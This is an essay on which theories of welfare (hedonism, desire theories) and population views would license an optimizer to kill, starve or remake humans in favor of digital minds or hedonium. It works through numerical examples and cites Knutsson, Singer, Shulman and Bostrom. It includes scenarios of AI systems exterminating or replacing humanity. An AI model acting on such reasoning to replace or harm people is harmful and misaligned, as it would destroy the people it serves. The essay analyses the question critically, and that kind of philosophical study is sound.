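# Which theories of welfare license an optimizer to replace existing beings

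## What it means to replace a being, and the example used throughout

Traditional utilitarianism is the moral theory that an act is right if and only if it leads to at least as great a sum of welfare as any other act open to the agent. Welfare here means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Knutsson (2017) tests the theory with a case he calls Suboptimal Earth. An agent is able to wipe out humanity, or every sentient creature on the planet, and put new sentient beings in their place. The newcomers might be machines, brains in vats or genetically modified organisms. The future sum of welfare would then be greater than if the killing did not happen, though possibly only slightly. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right.

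The people who die in this case need not be miserable. Knutsson's companion case, Suboptimal Paradise, has the same implication even though its world already contains no suffering. The only reason to replace the existing people is that the world would be slightly better with something else in their place.

A common reply is that killing on this scale would hardly ever be the best act in real life. That reply depends on what human agents can foresee and get away with, and doesn't change the objective. To examine the objective alone, we can imagine an *optimizer*, an agent that always takes the available act its objective ranks highest and has the power to carry it out. An objective *licenses* an act when it ranks no available alternative higher, and *requires* the act when it ranks every available alternative lower.

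An older version of the case shows the difference between licensing replacement and requiring it. Jamieson (1984), in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing*, reported that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of what he called the Replacement Argument, which says that a utilitarian cannot object to painlessly killing everyone now alive if equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. Because the new people are only equally happy, total welfare is the same either way, and the objective licenses the killing without requiring it. In Suboptimal Earth, replacement yields slightly more total welfare, so the objective requires it unless a third option does better.

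If the new beings could exist without making the old ones worse off, the greatest sum of welfare would come from having both. An optimizer therefore has a reason to replace anyone only where the two groups compete for something, such as energy, land, matter or money.

### From the larder to digital minds

The replaceability argument began as a defense of eating meat. *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry* (Delon 2016) traces it to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, who wrote in 1789 that people are better off for eating animals and that the animals "are never the worse for being dead". The essayist Leslie Stephen added in 1896 that meat eaters also cause animals to exist: "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." The argument combines these two remarks. The sale of one animal pays for raising the next, and if the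 next animal's life is as good as the rest of the first animal's life would have been, no welfare is lost overall.

Henry Salt, an early campaigner for animal rights, called this reasoning "the logic of the larder" and thought it was confused. He argued that claiming a pig gains by being born requires comparing its existence with its non-existence, and "of non-existence we can predicate nothing" (Salt, 1923, *A Metaphysic of the Larder*). He also objected that the argument could be used to excuse too much. Defenders of pigeon-shooting, fox-hunting and vivisection had all used it, and if a breeder may demand something from an animal in return for bringing it into existence, hardly any treatment is ruled out. His first objection is an early form of what philosophers now call a person-affecting view, on which benefits and harms matter as effects on particular beings.

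The philosopher Peter Singer sided with Salt in 1975 but had changed his mind by 1979. According to Delon, he did so because of Derek Parfit's work on choices that determine who will exist. In one of Parfit's cases, a woman conceives now and has a child with a significant disability. If she had waited three months, she would have had a different child without the disability. Her child has a life worth living and could never have had a better one, yet she seems to have done wrong, and it is hard to say why without giving weight to the child who was never born. It is doubtful how far this case supports replacement. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, objects that the woman creates one child in either case, whereas replacement is a choice between keeping a being and creating another.

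The best-known image in the debate comes from Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*. For a utilitarian who wants the greatest total, he writes, it is as if sentient beings were receptacles of something valuable, and it does not matter if one breaks so long as its contents pass to another without spilling. He warns against taking the picture too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, cannot exist apart from a conscious being. He also saw that the argument extends beyond livestock. If any happy being can replace another, then people should eliminate almost all humans to make way for the far larger number of small happy animals that the planet could sustain. Singer offered this as a reason for meat eaters to distrust the argument, and he held that persons, who want to go on living, are not replaceable as merely conscious animals are. Matheny and Chan (2005), in *Human diets and animal welfare*,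 made the related point that the resources used for animal products could bring a much greater number of animals into existence.

The early argument was about swapping one pig for another, but McMahan's definition compares the new being's life with the *remaining* life of the one killed. He calls a being replaceable if killing it painlessly can be permissible, provided that one also creates another being whose life would contain at least as much good as the first had left. He then separates one-for-one replacement from many-for-one. A theory might give an existing person's desire to live enough extra weight to block every one-for-one swap, but still permit replacement if the number of new people is large enough.

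Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, coined the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources. Robert Nozick had imagined such beings in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, and called them utility monsters. Shulman and Bostrom treat them as digital minds that engineers might build by many routes, including cheap copying in large numbers, low running costs, faster thought and more intense pleasure. They write that once such beings exist, the simple utilitarian conclusion is to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. They do not recommend this, and spend much of their paper looking for a compromise.

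Moving from pigs to software requires assuming that the new beings have welfare, which the animal debate could mostly take for granted. Philosophers disagree about this. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, 39% of those who answered accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it.

### Four forms of replacement

From here on, "replacement" means killing, starving, phasing out or remaking existing beings so that their resources go to other producers of welfare.

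In Suboptimal Earth, the agent kills the beings it replaces. This would be easy if they were software, and digital minds could be the victims of replacement as well as the beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a copy of the newest edition can replace a deleted mind at once, whereas a human replacement takes nine months to be born and then has to grow up. Economic pressure could make it very common to erase minds merely because they have become obsolete.

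An optimizer can also replace beings without attacking them, by withdrawing the resources they need. Knutsson imagines an artificial general intelligence (a system with at least human-level ability across a wide range of tasks) with roughly utilitarian values and ambitions beyond Earth. It might use up so many resources that people starve. Shulman and Bostrom describe how ordinary social policy could have a similar result without anyone deciding that humans should die. If a state pays the same basic income to humans and to digital minds that multiply quickly, the payment falls as the number of claimants grows. It approaches what a digital mind needs, which is less than a human can live on. Rationing by benefit would be no better for humans, since the money that keeps a human alive for one more day might support a digital mind for a year.

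A third possibility is to let a population dwindle. Everyone now alive lives out a full life, and few or no successors follow. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, whom Knutsson translates and quotes, asks why people should not step down in favor of wiser and happier beings, at first genetically improved ones and later artificial intelligences. Knutsson knows of no case where Tännsjö has defended killing everyone, and says he may have a peaceful and gradual change in mind. The philosopher Derek Shiller has defended replacing humanity in roughly this way. Rules against killing hardly apply to this form of replacement, because no one has to die early.

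Finally, an optimizer might keep everybody alive but change them until little of the original is left. Some changes would be welcome. Shulman and Bostrom expect advanced technology to let humans feel much more pleasure and less pain, but they warn that radical changes to a human psyche risk destroying personal identity. It is hard to say where improvement becomes replacement. In a thought experiment by Bernard Williams, which McMahan retells, a person learns that over the next hour a process will erase all their beliefs, desires, memories and character traits while the brain stays conscious, and that someone will then torture the body. It seems rational to fear the torture, so something of the person apparently survives even total erasure. Yet on McMahan's own account, the strength of a being's interest in its future depends on how closely its present mind is connected to its future mind,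 and after such an erasure almost no connection remains. The person might therefore still exist but have almost no stake in what happens afterward.

Philosophers disagree even about a much less drastic change. In a survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 54% of respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation is death, and 28% accepted or leaned toward the view that it is survival. It seems best to treat remaking as a matter of degree. An optimizer told to keep everyone alive, but not told what has to stay the same, could follow that instruction and still replace everyone.

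### One person or other minds

A small case with numbers makes it possible to compare objectives. Let the unit of welfare be one good human year. One person has lived 40 good years and would live 40 more. The resources that would keep this person going for those 40 years could instead support one of two groups:

- (A) ten rich minds, each with a lifetime welfare of 4,000;
- (B) 50,000 tiny minds, each with a lifetime welfare of 1.

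The figures are invented, but the choice between a few large minds and many small ones is real. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the better choice depends on how welfare grows with the resources a mind requires. If welfare grows more slowly than resources, vast numbers of tiny minds yield the greatest total welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds do. Human-sized minds would yield the most only if this relation changed in some special way at just our scale, which they think would be a somewhat suspicious coincidence.

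The *exchange ratio* is the welfare new beings would get from a set of resources, divided by the welfare existing beings would get from the same resources.

For A: (10 × 4,000) ÷ 40 = 40,000 ÷ 40 = 1,000.

For B: (50,000 × 1) ÷ 40 = 50,000 ÷ 40 = 1,250.

The divisor is 40 rather than 80 because the first 40 years have already happened. McMahan's definition of replaceability also compares a new life with the remainder of an old one. The classic argument about pigs requires a ratio of only 1. For an intermediate case, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy for one month of human life could run ten digital minds for a year. That gives 120 mind-months per human month, or a ratio of 120 if the months are equally good. They also think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, given enough hardware, so a ratio of 1,000 is not an extravagant guess.

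Groups A and B have similar ratios, but their individual members gain very different amounts. Each rich mind in A gains 100 times what the person would lose. Each tiny mind in B gains a fortieth of that loss, so none of them has as much at stake as the person does. Adding up the gains and losses ignores this difference, but other ways of counting take it into account.

The four forms of replacement also differ in their effects on welfare. Killing the person painlessly loses 40 units. Starving the person loses the same 40 units and adds the suffering of starvation. For an optimizer that adds up welfare, dwindling is by far the worst form, because a person who lives to 80 uses the resources that would have gone to the replacements. Waiting forgoes a net gain of 39,960 units in A and 49,960 in B, and frees only what the person's successors would have used. In remaking, the optimizer might turn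 the person into one of the ten rich minds. If the ten minds' future welfare still totals 40,000, the sum is the same whether or not the person survives the change.

### Why an objective needs two parts

The numbers above depend on the assumptions that there is a fact about how much welfare each mind has and that new minds' welfare counts. A theory of welfare settles the first. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* follows Parfit in sorting such theories into three families. On hedonism, welfare is pleasure minus pain. On a desire theory, it is the satisfaction of one's desires or preferences. On an objective-list theory, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a being whatever it feels or wants. These theories can disagree about a man whose closest friend secretly despises him and who never finds out. On hedonism, he loses nothing if he feels no worse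 for it. On a desire theory, he is worse off if he wanted the friendship to be real. On an objective-list theory that includes friendship, he is worse off even if he did not care whether it was real.

Objective-list theories are the most popular of the three among philosophers. Of the roughly 970 who answered the well-being question in Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 53% accepted or leaned toward an objective-list theory, 19% toward a desire theory and 13% toward hedonism, while 20% gave some other answer. (A few endorsed more than one.) However, the literature on replacement, from Bentham to Singer, has mostly been about pleasures and preferences.

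A theory of welfare can assign 40 to the person's remaining years and 4,000 to a rich mind, but it cannot by itself rank options that contain different beings and different numbers of them. Ranking them requires a *population view*, a rule for comparing outcomes that differ in which beings exist or how many. On the *total view*, the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it. An average view compares outcomes by welfare per being. The *prior-existence view* counts only beings who already exist or will exist whatever the agent chooses. The table applies all three views, counting only the beings in the example.

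| | Keep the person | A: ten rich minds | B: 50,000 tiny minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's lifetime welfare | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| New minds' welfare | 0 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Sum (total view) | 80 | 40,040 | 50,040 |
| Welfare per being (average view) | 80 | 3,640 | about 1 |
| Welfare that counts on the prior-existence view | 80 | 40 | 40 |

Given the same welfare figures, the total view requires B, the average view requires A, and the prior-existence view requires keeping the person. Singer likewise observes that whether hedonists must accept the replaceability argument depends on whose good they think counts.

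A population view also needs a theory of welfare, since "the greatest sum" has to be a sum of something. Suppose that each tiny mind in B has one long, mild pleasure and nothing else, so it has no desires, knowledge or friends. Hedonism might well give it a welfare of 1. A strict desire theory gives it 0, which makes B worthless even on the total view. An objective-list theory that counts pleasure as one good among several would give it a welfare between 0 and 1.

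For the total view to favor keeping the person, B's exchange ratio must drop below 1, which means each tiny life must be worth less than 40 ÷ 50,000, or 0.0008, of a good human year. That is about seven hours. Even if a theory discounts simple pleasures to a tenth or a hundredth of their hedonistic value, the total view still favors B over the person by a wide margin.

McMahan concludes that whether a form of utilitarianism makes persons replaceable depends on whether its reasons are impersonal or tied to particular individuals, and that its conception of welfare makes no difference. This looks nearly right for the total view, but the theory of welfare sets the exchange ratio between existing people and their possible replacements. It could therefore still protect existing people if it assigned little or no welfare to competitors that need few resources. Whether any of the three theories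 does this, for rich minds as well as tiny ones, depends on what it counts as good.

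## If welfare is pleasure

According to hedonism, everything other than pleasure and pain matters only through its effect on them. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) gives the example of knowledge, which is good to the degree that it brings more pleasure than pain, and bad to the degree that it brings more pain than pleasure. The same goes for a person's memories, friendships and plans.

This makes producers of pleasure interchangeable. A pleasure always belongs to someone, but how much it adds to the sum depends only on how good it feels and how long it lasts. In the example of the person with 40 good years left, a hedonist counts those years as 40 units and has nothing else about the person to weigh. An optimizer with a hedonistic objective would therefore look for the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure, minus pain, from the available resources. It would be surprising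 if that arrangement were human beings, since evolution shaped our pleasures to make us reproduce, not to make us happy.

### Where cheap pleasure could come from

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare from resources than humans do. Six of them matter to a hedonist. (The other three involve desires, or goods such as achievement and friendship.)

The most mundane reasons digital minds could produce more pleasure than humans are that they can be copied quickly and run cheaply. Anyone with spare hardware can copy software, and manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn enough to pay for it. A digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries. Each copy would also be cheap to keep, because it needs no housing or transport and doesn't suffer from bad weather,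 disease or aging. All this assumes that the software feels something, that hardware keeps getting cheaper, and that a second copy's pleasure counts in addition to the first's. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the old one. A hedonist can probably ignore that question, because two runs of the same mind would seem to contain two pleasures either way.

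Digital minds might also think faster. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom measure welfare by the time a mind experiences rather than clock time. However, until speeds approach the limits of the technology, doubling a mind's speed takes roughly twice the hardware, which could instead run two minds at the old speed. Greater speed therefore adds little pleasure per unit of hardware. But it increases how much one mind can gain, since a digital mind could use extra wealth to buy extra years of experience, which a human mostly can't do. This argument depends on felt time being the right measure of how long a pleasure lasts.

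*Hedonic skew* means letting a mind spend more of its time in the pleasant states that humans already know. Evolution limited how much time humans spend in them. The pleasure of eating depends on hunger, only a few people can enjoy high status, and boredom dulls most other pleasures. A designer could loosen these limits if they come from our evolutionary history and not from the nature of pleasure.

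*Hedonic range* is more speculative, because it requires pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Shulman and Bostrom argue that an animal can lose reproductive fitness much faster than it can gain it. A few moments in a fire can end all its chances to reproduce, while no meal or mating can add as much fitness in the same time. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and engineers could create pleasures as intense as those pains.

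The case for replacing existing beings with happier ones assumes that some pleasures are better than contentment. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* describes a view on which people act mainly to get rid of bothersome needs. If that is right, there may be no pleasures beyond a perfectly content state. A hedonist who accepted this, and who valued contentment only as the absence of pain, would see no gain in creating new minds. But this would not make existing people any safer. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, imagines an AI that discovers that every sentient being has more suffering than pleasure. The highest total it can reach is zero, so it tries to exterminate everyone without replacing them.

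If there is room for more pleasure, the advantages multiply. Shulman and Bostrom's energy example gives a ratio of 120. If looser limits on enjoyment made each digital month three times as pleasant, the ratio would be 360, and if designers also made the pleasures ten times as intense, it would be 3,600. The factors of three and ten are invented, but the ratio doesn't depend on any single advantage, and even the mundane ones could put it far above 1.

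### Tiny minds and giant minds

The remaining route is the size of the mind. A simple formula captures Shulman and Bostrom's argument that human size is unlikely to be best. Suppose that a mind costing *c* units of resources has welfare proportional to *c*^*a*, where *a* is some fixed number. A budget *R* pays for *R*/*c* such minds, so total welfare is proportional to

(*R*/*c*) × *c*^*a* = *R* × *c*^(*a* − 1).

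If *a* is less than 1, a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the resources it uses, so total welfare rises as the minds get smaller. With *a* = 0.5, dividing one mind's resources equally among 100 minds gives each a tenth of the original's welfare, which makes the total ten times as large. If *a* is greater than 1, the total rises as the minds get larger. With *a* = 1.5, merging 100 equal minds into one produces a mind with 1,000 times the welfare of each, which also makes the total ten times as large. If *a* is 1, the size of the minds doesn't affect the total.

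For human-sized minds to produce the most welfare from a given amount of resources, welfare would have to grow faster than resource use up to our size and more slowly beyond it. Shulman and Bostrom allow that this might follow naturally from accounts that tie well-being to human nature, but hedonism is not such an account. They add that even if our brains were the best size, they would hardly have the best design. Much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people appear to be just as aware as people with perfect eyesight. An optimizer could leave out that visual processing and use the freed resources to produce more pleasure.

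Sebo assumes that an insect can feel less pleasure than a human, and imagines a population of insects so large that it feels more in total than a human population. Other things being equal, a hedonist who wants the greatest total should bring about the insects rather than the humans. Sebo calls this the *rebugnant conclusion*, after Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

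Sebo thinks it is better to accept this conclusion than to give up the theory that leads to it. He expects utilitarians to keep favoring humans and other large animals for now, because nobody knows how to give insects good lives, especially in species that have huge numbers of young, most of which die early, and because the long-run future may depend on humanity's survival. Neither reason would restrain an optimizer for long, since it would have the power to make insects' lives good and wouldn't need humans to look after the future. Sebo can imagine utilitarians who expand into space and come to prefer large solar-powered networks of happy artificial minds to habitats for humans and animals.

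He asks which beings to create and does not propose killing anyone. In a review essay, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong consider more extreme possibilities, including exterminating humans in favor of microbes or "ecstatic supercomputers". They argue that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves "radical deprioritization", though they recognize that people might find this absurd enough to reject the principles.

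### Hedonium

The most efficient product of this search would be *hedonium*, which the EA Forum page *Hedonium* defines as resources arranged in the best way for producing pleasurable experience. Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how an AI with hedonism as its final goal might produce pleasure. The AI would build extremely efficient computers and use them to run euphoric minds, leaving out every faculty that pleasure doesn't require. The minds might be nothing but reward circuitry, with no memory, senses or language. The AI could simulate them coarsely, look up the results of common computations in a table instead of repeating them, and let many minds share most of their machinery. In a later passage, which Häggström quotes, Bostrom points out that simulating existing human brains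 is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so "a likely consequence is that we all die".

Hedonium need not be especially intense. Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman's essay, observes that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the largest sum of pleasure. It is an open question whether that sum would come from a few very intense experiences or from many mild ones.

In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), the philosopher David Pearce compares two ways of filling the universe with happiness. In a *utilitronium shockwave*, self-replicating probes spread at close to the speed of light and turn whole galaxies into uniform matter optimized for bliss. ("Utilitronium" often means the same as "hedonium".) With *gradients of bliss*, thinking minds remain and their moods still vary, but even the low points could be better than the best that people feel today.

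Pearce thinks the first prospect appeals to almost no one partly because people expect it would destroy their identity. People whose usual level of happiness rises seem to keep most of their values and memories, whereas blissful matter made from their atoms wouldn't seem to be them. He also argues that uniform bliss is incompatible with intelligence, because an intelligent mind has to respond differently to better and worse stimuli.

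An optimizer with a hedonistic objective would give these considerations no weight of their own. Any dip in mood is lost pleasure, and storing memories takes resources. It would keep minds with gradients of bliss only while they were useful, perhaps for maintaining the hedonium. Pearce accepts that classical utilitarianism seems to require converting all accessible matter, including humans and other animals, into hedonium. But he thinks even strict utilitarians must work toward gradients of bliss for the foreseeable future.

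### Pleasure without a life

Hedonium probably wouldn't contain anyone with a life. A circuit that can't remember or plan can't look back on anything or look forward to anything. If welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it, it is unclear whose welfare hedonium would produce.

A hedonist can answer that a pleasure needs someone to feel it, even if that subject has no life history. Pearce offers some support by noting that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or that they lose their sense of identity during it. The comparison is imperfect because they expect that sense to return within minutes. Still, this is probably the answer most consistent with hedonism, and it gives existing people no advantage over hedonium.

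Perhaps nothing can feel pleasure unless it also has desires, memories and some awareness of itself over time. The most efficient source of pleasure would then be something more like a person. But an optimizer that learned this would include those faculties in the most efficient form that worked. The exchange ratio would fall, perhaps by a lot, without giving the optimizer a reason to keep the humans. It's also risky to assume that pleasure requires these faculties. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness, once specific enough to apply to computers, seem to allow extremely minimal systems to be conscious.

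A hedonist could also stipulate that pleasure counts only when it is part of a life. That rules out hedonium, but if pleasure is the only good, it is hard to see why being part of a life should matter. Any reason for it to matter looks like a second good. The amended theory also wouldn't protect the person in our example, because the ten rich minds could have lives too.

### How far to trust the exchange ratio

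All of these routes assume that machines can feel. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mainly digital minds and AI researchers, forecasters, philosophers and other academics. The median estimates were a 90% probability that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle, 20% that they will exist by 2030 and 65% that they will exist by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

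Doubts of this size would make little difference to an optimizer that maximizes expected welfare. With an exchange ratio of 1,000, replacing the person has the higher expected total if there is more than a 1-in-1,000 chance that the new minds feel as much as supposed, rather than nothing. Sebo discusses an extreme version, *Pascal's bugging*, in which a large enough population of microbes could take priority over humans even if microbes are astronomically unlikely to be sentient. Ignoring astronomically small probabilities would avoid this result, but it wouldn't help a hedonist who thinks digital minds have even a 10% chance of feeling pleasure.

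The respondents were more skeptical about individual minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare would come from such minds ten years after the first digital mind. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero. These answers forecast what people will build in that decade. One reason for skepticism was that companies would have little commercial motive to build such minds, but an optimizer wouldn't need a commercial motive. Some respondents also thought that welfare may grow more slowly than computing power. That would count against giant minds, but by the argument about size it would favor tiny ones. The survey didn't cover tiny minds, because it asked only about minds with at least roughly human capacity.

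The value of faster experience is uncertain for a different reason. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) argues that a pain isn't worse merely because it feels longer, and he expects the same to hold for pleasure. On one of the two accounts he examines, time feels slow when people's thoughts speed up relative to events around them, as many report from accidents. But a pain doesn't seem any worse just because the sufferer's other thoughts are racing.

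On the other account, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and time feels slow when more frames fit into each second. This could make a pain worse if people were unconscious between frames and the extra frames filled the gaps. Even then, if a frame lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap lasts *y*, filling the gaps multiplies the pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*. If frames and gaps are equally long, the pain can at most double. It could become a million times worse only if we were normally conscious for about a millionth of our waking lives.

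Many people find it obvious that a computer replaying a woman's entire mental life would produce the same amount of pleasure whether the replay took under an hour or decades, because both runs feel the same from the inside. Mogensen replies that whether they feel the same depends on which moments we compare. If we match moments by the clock, the runs differ. If we match them by felt time, the runs are the same, but this assumes that felt time is what matters. And if any way of matching is allowed, a constant pain lasting two seconds is no worse than one lasting one second, which is hard to believe. A commenter on the EA Forum's page for Mogensen's paper suggests a version without computers, in which two identical brains undergo the same physical events, but one at twice the speed. It seems odd that the faster brain should get only half the pleasure, so the question is far from settled.

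If Mogensen is right, the exchange ratio falls wherever it depends on how fast minds run. Suppose each rich mind in group A gets its 4,000 good years by running 100 times faster than a human for 40 calendar years. By the clock, each mind has only 40 years and the ten together have 400, so the ratio drops from 1,000 to 10, which still favors replacement on the total view. An optimizer that counted pleasure by the clock might also slow minds down. If a mind running at half speed needs half the hardware, the same hardware can run twice as many minds, each with as much pleasure per hour as before. The optimizer would end up running vast numbers of very slow minds, and existing people would be no better off.

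The most basic difficulty is whether pleasures in very different minds have a common measure. Shulman's essay asks how many "hedons", or units of pleasure, one could produce per joule of energy. Knutsson doesn't dispute that some beings could feel more pleasure than humans do, but he asks what a hedon is. He compares the question to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody can answer without knowing what counts as one unit of each. One proposal defines the unit as the smallest difference in pleasure that a subject can notice. This might work roughly for people in an experiment, but a machine built to produce as many noticeable differences as possible might score highly on this measure without feeling anything very strongly.

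If there is no common measure of pleasure, a hedonistic objective can't rank a world of humans against a world of hedonium, so it would license both if nothing else ranked higher. In practice, the builders of an optimizer would have to define a unit of pleasure for it, and the optimizer would produce whatever scored best by that definition, even if the result felt nothing.

Under hedonism, an optimizer can therefore gain much more pleasure than it loses by replacing a person with new minds. Hedonism alone doesn't license the replacement, because it doesn't settle whether pleasure in beings who don't yet exist is a reason to create them. The prior-existence view still requires keeping the person, however much pleasure the new minds would feel. A hedonistic optimizer with that view would use its resources to make existing people happier. It might still turn them into something close to hedonium,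 since hedonism gives it no reason to preserve anything about them except their pleasure.

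## If welfare is getting what one wants

A hedonistic optimizer gives no independent weight to people's desire to go on living. A desire theory seems to protect existing people better, because if welfare is the satisfaction of desires, killing someone who wants to live frustrates one of their strongest desires and most of their plans.

Singer argues that persons are not replaceable because they have desires about their own future. By a person he means a being that sees itself as existing over time and can therefore want a longer life. He thinks some animals are conscious but not self-conscious. Such an animal wants food or relief from pain now, but it expects nothing when it falls asleep and has no awareness when it wakes of having existed before. If a farmer painlessly kills it in its sleep and creates a similar animal, then from the animals' perspective this is no different from one animal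 sleeping and waking. A person may want to finish a degree, have children or stay alive. Death frustrates these desires, and the birth of somebody else does not make up for that.

Singer accepts that if animals without self-awareness are replaceable, so are humans at a similar mental level. He imagines a society that grows a clone of every child as a source of organs. The clones' minds never develop beyond an infant's, and they live happily until doctors painlessly kill them. Organ recipients' payments fund the next generation of clones. He thinks that anyone who uses the replaceability argument to defend eating meat will find it hard to object to this practice, unless they favor humans merely for being human.

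The line is not sharp, either. In the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Taking Life* (2011), an online discussion of Singer's chapter, the philosopher Lori Gruen describes a cow that sets off for greener grass. Someone who painlessly kills her on the way frustrates a desire that she could satisfy only by staying alive, even if she has no concept of life or death. Singer replied that he now saw differences of degree, and that killing such an animal is wrong, but less seriously wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its own future. By the same reasoning, a digital mind with plans for the next ten thousand years might lose more by dying than any human would.

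### Hart's objection

According to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995), Singer at first tentatively combined two population views, applying the total view to beings without self-awareness and the prior-existence view to persons. He dropped this idea in the second edition of *Practical Ethics*. By then he thought that preference utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximize the satisfaction of preferences, was enough on its own to distinguish persons from other beings.

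The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a reason to doubt this in his review of the first edition. Preference utilitarianism is still a maximizing theory, and it already allows other people's desires to outweigh a person's desire to live. Hart asked why new desires, created to replace that desire, could not outweigh it too.

In the running example, suppose the person's remaining 40 years would contain satisfied desires worth 40 units, and the lives of the ten rich minds in group A would contain satisfied desires worth 40,000. The desire to live might deserve extra weight, but it would need a great deal to close that gap. An optimizer that adds up satisfied desires would replace the person as readily as one that adds up pleasures. Mark Bernstein, another philosopher in the National Humanities Center discussion, raised a one-for-one version in which a near-copy of him could exist only after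 his death and would satisfy more of his desires than Bernstein would have.

The desire to live may give some people even less protection than this. Zuolo (2016), in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?*, quotes Suzanne Uniacke's observation that if killing is bad because it prevents desires from coming true, a desire counts against killing only if it would otherwise have come true. Someone with intense but hopeless desires loses no satisfaction by dying and is spared some frustration.

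### The debit view

Singer replies to Hart that creating a desire and then satisfying it is not in itself a gain. Anyone who imagines having another person's unsatisfied desire will want to satisfy it, because that is what it means to have the desire. Whether to acquire a new desire is a separate question. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. They do take a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but only because they already want the pleasure of the meal.

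On his *debit view*, each new unsatisfied desire puts a debit in a moral ledger. Satisfying the desire cancels the debit but adds no credit. If someone dies with unsatisfied desires, those debits remain. Satisfying a newcomer's desires can't cancel them, because satisfying a desire cancels only the debit that desire created.

To score the example this way, suppose the person's present desires about the next 40 years total 40 units, and the new minds' desires total 40,000 units in A and 50,000 in B. (The tiny minds in B now have desires as well as mild pleasure.) The last row adds an ordinary child whose lifetime desires total 80 units.

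| | Person's present desires | Newcomers' desires | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the person, who gets everything they want | 0 | none | 0 |
| A or B, with every new desire satisfied | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| A, with 1% of new desires frustrated | −40 | −400 | −440 |
| B, with 1% of new desires frustrated | −40 | −500 | −540 |
| Keep the person and add a child, with 1% of the child's desires frustrated | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

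In this example, replacement is a net loss at any exchange ratio. The balance is −40 even if all the new minds' desires are satisfied, and if some are not, adding more minds lowers it further. An optimizer with this objective would have no reason to fill the universe with happy planners, except where existing beings wanted it to.

The last row shows the drawback of this protection. The debit view explains why it is wrong to create a child who will be miserable, although nobody has a duty to create a happy one. But everyone has some desires that are never fulfilled, so even the best life anyone can realistically hope for leaves a small debit. The view therefore implies that it would have been better if none of us had been born, as Singer himself points out.

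The debit view may not protect everyone who already exists. Death frustrates a person's present desires, but it also prevents later desires, some of which would have gone unsatisfied. Suppose someone's present desires total 40 units, half of which would never be satisfied if they lived, and their later desires would add another 25 units of frustration. Living on gives a balance of −45 and painless death gives −40, so an optimizer would kill this person even without a replacement.

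The philosopher Christoph Fehige developed a closely related doctrine, *antifrustrationism*, in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). He assumes that the value of a world depends only on the preferences in it and on whether they are satisfied or frustrated, and argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes his slogan: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

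Singer's debit view and Fehige's doctrine treat new desires alike, but Singer was willing to add another kind of value that could make a life worth creating. If preferences are all that matter, as Fehige assumes, nothing in a new life can offset even one frustrated desire. An antifrustrationist optimizer might still let a couple have a child if their desire for one outweighed all the frustration that the child, and perhaps the child's descendants, would ever experience.

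### Can a satisfied desire be worth nothing?

Singer does not want to conclude that an empty universe is best. He compares a Nonsentient Universe, in which nothing ever feels anything, with a Peopled Universe, where several billion people have love, friendship and meaningful work but do not get everything they want. The Peopled Universe seems obviously better to him. He therefore suggests that some value is also *preference-independent*, which might include pleasure, love, knowledge and the appreciation of beauty. He admits that this gives up a great advantage of theories with a single value, since it is hard to see how to trade off the two kinds of value.

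In the National Humanities Center discussion, the philosopher Leslie Francis objected that a utilitarian must allow such trade-offs, letting large enough credits outweigh a debit, and Singer agreed. He claimed only that creating a new being with an equally good life does not make up for killing a person. He had not shown that it is always wrong to kill one being to replace it with another whose life would be much better. On the debit view, the value of that much better life can't come from satisfying new desires, so it would have to be independent of preferences. In group A, each new mind has 100 times as much to gain as the person has to lose, so Singer's concession covers the case that matters most here.

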